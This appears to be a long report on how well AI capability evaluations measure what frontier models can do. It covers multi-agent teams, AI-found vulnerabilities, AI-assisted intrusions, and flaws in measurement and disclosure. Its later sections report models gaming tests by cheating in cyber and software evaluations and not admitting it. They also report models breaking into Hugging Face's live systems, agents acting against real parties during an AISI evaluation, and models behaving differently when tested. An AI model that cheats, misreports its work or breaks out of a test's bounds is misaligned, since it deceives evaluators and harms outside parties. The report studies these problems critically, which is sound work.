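Developers' own results are more favourable to teams, particularly for web search, where agents can follow different leads at once. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's report that a team outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test. However, the search-software company Chroma notes that token use explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may have come from doing more searching.

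Newer models show a smaller gain. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent alone and 93.3 per cent as a team, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. *mythos 5 just got released*, in the newsletter natural20, adds that teams gave the best scores for the time taken. This matters to a customer who is waiting for an answer, but parallel agents can use many more tokens in the same time.

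There is less public evidence on how AI agents coordinate than on their abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 has about five pages on multi-agent tests, under general capabilities, compared with about 14 on cybersecurity and 16 on chemical and biological risks. The July card for Claude Opus 5 included team tests in web browsing and programming, but the September card has only the programming test, so outsiders can't follow progress on team web browsing. None of the controlled experiments above had teams break into a network or help a person with laboratory biology. Even the UK AI Security Institute's results on its hardest cyber range came from models working alone.

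### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In the largest public example, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

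The proof shows what the whole system could do, but not how much the messages between agents contributed. OpenAI reported no run in which the same number of agents worked without communicating. If each agent had a one in 2,000 chance of finding the proof on its own, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents would find it was over 99 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance for one agent, and the successful run doesn't reveal it. It may have been practically zero, in which case coordination was essential.

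OpenAI's staff also did some of the coordinating. After nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. Any of these steps might have determined the outcome.

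To measure the value of communication, OpenAI would have to repeat the work with the same model, number of tokens, tools and human guidance, but with messages between agents turned off. It would also need many problems, since one success or failure could be luck. Each run would cost millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but may not show how thousands of agents behave. The largest teams that Kim, Gu and colleagues tested had nine agents.

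## What has been seen outside the tests

If models are as good at finding flaws and attacking networks as the tests suggest, software makers with access to the models should be reporting more vulnerabilities, and investigators should be finding that real attackers use models. There is evidence of both. This evidence involves real software and real defenders, which most tests lack, but there is no comparison group, and much of what happens goes unreported.

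### A rise in reported vulnerabilities

Software makers and researchers record flaws in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), usually with a severity score from 0 to 10. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries, those scoring 7 or more, from 21 organisations that include Microsoft, Apple and Linux. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262 per cent above.

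The count kept rising over the summer. A later analysis by Epoch AI (2026) gives about 1,550 such flaws for June and 2,500 for July, while the monthly record before the announcement was about 490. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that adds entries to the catalogue, and continues into December:

| Month | High- and critical-severity flaws, all organisations |
|---|---|
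| Average month in 2025 | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

The small fall in November may disappear, because 1,493 of that month's entries still had no severity score, compared with 866 in October. The rise began before the April announcement. Epoch AI notes that people were already using Mythos Preview to find flaws, which may explain part of the March figure.

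The table shows when organisations published flaws, which can be months after somebody found them. By convention, finders give software makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public, so they probably found many of the July flaws in the spring.

Counts also depend on reporting habits. After Linux began issuing its own CVE entries in February 2024, it created them for thousands of bug fixes. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program used on billions of devices, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month in July 2026 so that they could rest. Around the middle of that year, FIRST, an association of security teams, found that total entries were more than 46 per cent above its forecast. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's forecasters attributed this to changes in reporting as well as to AI. Changes in reporting alone are unlikely to explain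 a fivefold rise at 21 established organisations within four months.

### A better model or a bigger search

The rise could reflect more searching rather than a better model. Anthropic was subsidising the search through Project Glasswing, and the number of searchers grew too. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 organisations would join the first 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI had started a similar programme in May.

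If a company goes from 100 runs a month to 500 and finds five times as many flaws, the model need not have improved. But companies search more partly because better models make it worthwhile. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes earlier experiments with models such as GPT-4, which raised so many false alarms that Mozilla could not use them on a large scale.

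To separate the two effects, someone would have to run an old and a new model on the same code with the same tools and budget. The public accounts from companies that used Mythos Preview do not include such a comparison with full results, though some come closer than others.

### What Mozilla, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks could observe

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, between 60 and 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of April's bugs in the search that Mozilla announced and roughly 37 more that Mozilla fixed in other releases, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Mozilla's engineers had to repair these bugs, so they were well placed to know that the bugs were real.

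Mozilla was less able to judge how much of the increase came from the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 271 flaws are more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Between the two searches, however, Mozilla had built a system that runs many copies of a model at once, each looking for a flaw in one file and writing a test case to prove it. Mozilla credits both the models and this system.

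Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity, but it usually does not build exploits to check whether an attacker could use them. It also recorded failed attempts, which a count of bugs leaves out. The models repeatedly tried one way of escaping the browser's sandbox and failed each time because Mozilla had already changed Firefox's design to prevent it.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, came closest to a controlled comparison. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and put other leading models through the same system. The other models found a fair number of the same bugs. Mythos Preview could also show that an attacker could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, while the other models tended to stop before that point. This agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion from the benchmarks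 that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits. But Cloudflare did not publish how many bugs each model found, and considered a clean comparison difficult.

The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with new AI models. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) lists 26 CVE entries for May, covering 75 separate issues. The company usually has fewer than five entries a month. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) bases its sevenfold figure on the 75 issues, while counting entries gives an increase of a little over fivefold. This was the company's first full scan with the new models and would have picked up flaws that had accumulated over years, so later months may not show the same increase.

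Palo Alto Networks used several models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that they caught different flaws. This is good evidence that the newest models were useful together, but it shows little about how much better any one of them was than its predecessor. In April the company had also said that AI did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, in less than three weeks. That comparison measures effort and doesn't show how many more flaws the models found. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against AI-driven attacks, so it, like Cloudflare, has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

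### curl's one minor flaw, and the others

curl's experience at first looked very different. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, had expected a long list of flaws from Mythos Preview and received five. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed one of them, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned, and the last was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been mainly marketing, while acknowledging that it might do better on other software.

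Stenberg and the security team know the code well and could judge whether each flaw was real. They also knew what earlier tools had found. AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy flaws for the next model to find. But someone else ran Mythos Preview on the code and sent a report, so the result reflects one search that Stenberg did not control.

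Epoch AI inferred from this result that earlier models had apparently already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, but later discoveries make that doubtful. About a month after the scan, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, counted 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. By November the project had confirmed 81 for the year. The May scan had found one flaw in curl. Other searches went on to find dozens, and a more thorough search with the same model might have found some of them.

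One of the later finds was a serious flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. An Anthropic employee found it in September using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated its severity high, the first curl flaw to get that rating since 2023. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be very difficult, but the project still brought its next release forward by two weeks.

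Anthropic does not seem to say officially which model the scanner uses, so neither this find nor the scanner's next results can be credited to a particular model. In November the scanner sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it claimed to remove.

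### When a bug counts as a vulnerability

Five out of 45 is 11 per cent, which seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 per cent of those valid.

The two figures use different standards. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the software's maintainers never intended to protect against it. By roughly that standard, 41 of the 45 findings in curl were valid, or 91 per cent, but the scanner was usually wrong to call them security problems. curl's maintainers had also recently become stricter about what they count as a low-severity vulnerability. As in any bug test, the result depended on what the program's makers had decided it should do.

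Models also tend to overrate how serious flaws are. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and confirmed the rating for 62.4 per cent of them. Experts had agreed with the model's ratings much more often in Anthropic's smaller check in April.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking the public to trust its totals of flaws without seeing the details. He also found it odd that maintainers had patched so few of them (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic withholds the details to give maintainers time to fix the flaws. It now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can eventually check that a flaw it reveals matches the earlier record.

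By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew that 629 of them, about 12 per cent, had been repaired. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. No capability test measures the delay between report and patch, but that delay affects how much a model's skill at finding flaws helps defenders.

### Models in real intrusions

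Much of the public evidence about attackers comes from AI companies that noticed people misusing their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is an early example. Qasim (2025) reports in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers used Claude to automate large parts of a campaign against government agencies, technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and broke into a few of them.

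Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, about seven months before AISI reported that a model had completed The Last Ones. Models were therefore helping with real break-ins before one could take over even a weakly defended test network alone. The attackers had people to do whatever Claude did not, and they could try many organisations without needing to succeed against most of them. The models' failures on the range were therefore not proof that they posed no danger to real companies.

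Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malicious software, while 6.5 per cent had used it to help move through a network they had already entered. The second group, about 54 accounts, was doing the kind of work that evaluations on simulated networks test. But the data end just before the April 2026 models, which were much better at this work, so they are weak evidence of how attackers use newer models.

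Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, according to CyberScoop (2026). CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The cases may show criminals doing things that once required a state's resources. But measuring how much the model contributed would require a comparison with what the same people could have done without it, as in the randomised trials in biology.

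Anthropic knows only about the misuse that it detects on its own models. Careful attackers may run an open-weight model privately, where no AI company can monitor them. As open-weight models improve, company reports may cover a shrinking share of AI-assisted attacks, so a fall in reported cases would not necessarily mean fewer attacks.

In December 2026, the NCSC warned that the newest models could possibly, even probably, break into some British companies' networks. It inferred this from AISI's Zero Energy test and the security of ordinary companies, not from a count of AI-driven break-ins.

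### The Binance theft

It can be hard to say what AI contributed to an attack, even a well-documented one. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

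The tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that it was the only new element in the theft, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems, but it is little evidence that the attackers had a model capable of breaking into an exchange. They may have used other models during their preparations without leaving a trace. No one knows whether they would have found another way in if Binance had not had the tool.

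### Two evaluations that reached real systems

Two events in July 2026 gave more direct evidence of what models can do on their own. Epoch AI recounts that OpenAI models undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate evaluation in which agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though AISI found no evidence that this caused harm.

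The Hugging Face case shows that models can find and combine zero-days on a company's live systems without human guidance. The AISI case is weaker evidence of ability because the most serious attempts failed. One of them failed when a person noticed something wrong, whereas Zero Energy had no one who did.

Both cases also show that evaluators cannot count on a model to stay inside a test. AISI had allowed internet access so the models could download tools and had no monitoring designed to stop a run in progress. It now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

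## Errors in the measurement

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the test is well made, and many tests are not. Cheating can push a score above what the model can do, while broken tasks or a poor set-up push it below. A test can also accurately measure an ability other than the one it is named after.

### Scores that are too high

In a capture-the-flag task, a model that gets the hidden string by breaking the rules passes the check without showing that it can exploit the planted weakness. In software testing terms, the check is an unsound oracle for the skill, because it accepts some runs it should reject. Cheating may take skill too, but getting around one institute's test set-up is weak evidence that a model could attack a company.

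In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models it studied had tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as using a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, based on 475 runs of each model:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
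|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table, 67 runs against 37, is probably too large to be luck, but models in neighbouring rows may not really differ. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models.

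AISI used another language model to look for the attempts in the transcript of each run, which records the tested model's reasoning and actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. Because it misses some, AISI treats the rates as minimums. If the monitor caught four attempts in five and raised no false alarms, the true rate for GPT-5.4 would be about 18 per cent.

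These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt does not raise a score. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and the institute knows of no successful cheating in the results it reports. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting suspicious behaviour separately in successful and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating happens in failed runs, it has hardly inflated the score.

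Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked, the models did not reliably admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

How often a model cheats also depends on the test. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for this behaviour, found rates from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Changing one sentence of the instructions for a chess task made cheating much rarer. Explicit reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating, but one model cheated more after a reminder to do its own work. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model that rarely cheated on one test will rarely cheat on another.

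### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks before the model's release, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The model's 50 per cent time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
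| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if the cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the five cheating runs, the rate is two out of five, or 40 per cent.

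Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated rests on an assumption about what it would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gives the model credit only for what it has demonstrated, but can make the score too low because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that they would have gone like the others, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

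The effect was so large because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few runs can move the fitted curve a long way. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

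### Scores that are too low

Weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) compared low and high elicitation of Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that the model scored 33 per cent with low elicitation and 62.2 per cent with high elicitation.

Starace ran a similar comparison with newer models, testing five of them with three scaffolds each on 139 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds. This figure leaves out runs that a software fault had spoiled, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool, which may explain some of the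 difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on these questions than the smaller Claude models did.

No scaffold is best for every model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested several models with each of four general-purpose scaffolds and found that the ranking of the scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. A scaffold from the model's own developer doesn't always help either. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 4.4 points higher with its developer's scaffold than with Inspect, a general-purpose one, but a GLM model scored 6.8 points lower with its developer's scaffold than with Inspect.

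Similar averages can also hide differences between scaffolds. The Qwen model in that experiment solved 75 of 570 cases only with its family's scaffold and 59 only with Inspect. The two scores differed by less than 3 points, but the outcomes differed on nearly a quarter of the cases. Some of these differences are due to chance, since the researchers ran each case only three times per scaffold. Still, an evaluator who used only one scaffold would probably have missed some things the model could do.

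Refusals also lower scores if the evaluator leaves a model's safeguards on and counts each refusal as a failure. A model that could answer 60 per cent of a set of questions, but refuses 35 per cent of them at random, would score 39 per cent. Some refusals are hard to notice because a model may stop working on the task without giving a reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and to read transcripts of failed runs for signs of refusal.

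Some evaluation tasks are impossible to solve. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, where a model acts as a customer service agent for an airline, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the policy the model had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and the other eight had faulty data or grading. The researchers measured how often 13 agents succeeded at a task five times in a row. The average was 20.8 per cent on all the tasks and 40.0 per cent on the 25 tasks without errors, which means the agents averaged about 1.6 per cent on the 25 flawed tasks.

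The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were likely to find errors that lowered scores and to miss any that raised them. The corrected figure may therefore be somewhat too high. Even so, the agents could do more than the original score indicated.

A broken task can also lead a model to cheat. In the starkest case in AISI's study, the institute had accidentally made a cyber task impossible. The model tried so persistently to get around the rules that it triggered a security alert in AISI's systems, though it did no damage. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have recorded an ordinary failure.

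A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Tests that measure something else

Even without cheating or broken tasks, a score can mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the ability the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a trait such as personality directly and must infer it from answers to questions.

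*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks, from papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41 per cent had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4 per cent) offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

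When a mathematics exam is written for people without calculators, the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on the exam would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. A benchmark may also require answers in a complicated format. A model that produces the right answer in the wrong format then loses marks, even though the benchmark was not meant to test formatting.

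The review covers academic benchmarks, and most of the tests in AISI's or OpenAI's evaluations are newer. Bean and colleagues also counted a paper as giving evidence of validity even if its authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The share of benchmarks with convincing evidence is therefore probably below 53.4 per cent.

The τ-Bench tasks show why this matters when choosing a model. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the sound tasks, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy roughly four times as often. An airline that relied on the score would have thought the two models equally suitable.

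Automatic marking creates a similar problem, because evaluators tend to choose tasks that a computer can check. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding by Whitfill and colleagues (2026) that software maintainers would reject half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's automatic checks. A repair can work and still be too badly written to keep, so the benchmark measures only part of what people usually mean by repairing software.

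METR has begun to use tasks that require more judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on programming tasks therefore does not show that a model can do the parts of a researcher's job that are harder to check. However, tests of these skills need skilled people to mark them, and those people may disagree.

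For dangerous abilities, evaluators can check an easy-to-run test against a more realistic one. For example, they could check written biology questions against the Active Site trial.

### Who tests, and with what means

Developers are in the best position to test their own models because they can start during training, remove the safeguards and use as much computing power as they are willing to pay for. But they have a commercial interest in low scores for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, though both groups still work for the same company.

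Outside evaluators have less reason to want a particular result and may disagree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An outside evaluator can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version with fewer restrictions, access to the model's full reasoning and a guide to setting up the company's own scaffold. Some testers get less. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some now have days instead of weeks before a release. They often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

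Limits on an evaluator's time and usage make low scores more likely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but evaluators also need time to learn how the model behaves, repair tasks and have several people review suspicious runs. An evaluator with only a few days has to skip some of this work. A usage cap also cuts off long attempts. AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its cyber tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

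Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluator may therefore hesitate to publish a harsh report or demand more time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing a model just before release is too late if the model might cause harm on its own.

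New tests are also becoming expensive. To be sure that a model has not memorised the answers, an evaluator needs flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw, known as a zero-day, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Buying 40 of them, the number of flaws in CVE-Bench, would cost $2 million to $4 million. Reporting the flaws would then make the test out of date, but keeping them secret would leave the software's users exposed.

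One leading AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet to find new vulnerabilities. This would avoid the cost of buying them, but it would put real systems at risk, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### What evaluators publish and what they withhold

A bug report can include a test case that reproduces the failure, as the Firefox reports did, so the developers don't have to trust whoever sent it. Readers of a capability evaluation often can't repeat it, because the model is unreleased, the tasks are private or the runs cost too much. They have to judge the result from what the evaluator publishes.

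A score without a description of the elicitation is, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out, only a claim about one test configuration. Official guidance therefore asks for much more than the score. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the international network that wrote the guidance on refusals, sets out a minimum:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the kind of use it concerns
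- what the evaluator measured and how
- the exact model or system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the result
- any conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

In the network's example of why uncertainty matters, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. In its longer guidance, the network also asks evaluators to keep complete records of each run, including the model version and the instructions, so that somebody can check the result later.

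The US standards agency, NIST, is preparing similar guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary.

The same network advises evaluators to withhold some details. Publishing methods that bypass safeguards, or test questions about weapons, could help people misuse a model. Publishing a test set could also ruin the test, because developers may train later models on it. The network suggests giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and describing private questions in general terms so that readers can still judge the test.

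Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information could serve safety as well as Anthropic's profits if slower competition leaves more time for precautions. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the removals, but readers can't check how well the missing evidence supports those conclusions.

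METR considers it reasonable for developers to review reports for trade secrets, because this lets them share technical details they would otherwise withhold. Kirgis and colleagues accept that secrecy, privacy and the risk of spoiling a test are real concerns, but object that developers ask the public to trust benchmark results without evidence. They want developers to release transcripts by default, if necessary only to approved independent evaluators. Restricted release would let outsiders look for cheating, refusals and broken tasks without making the material public.

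Even with such access, evaluators may not have full control over what they publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
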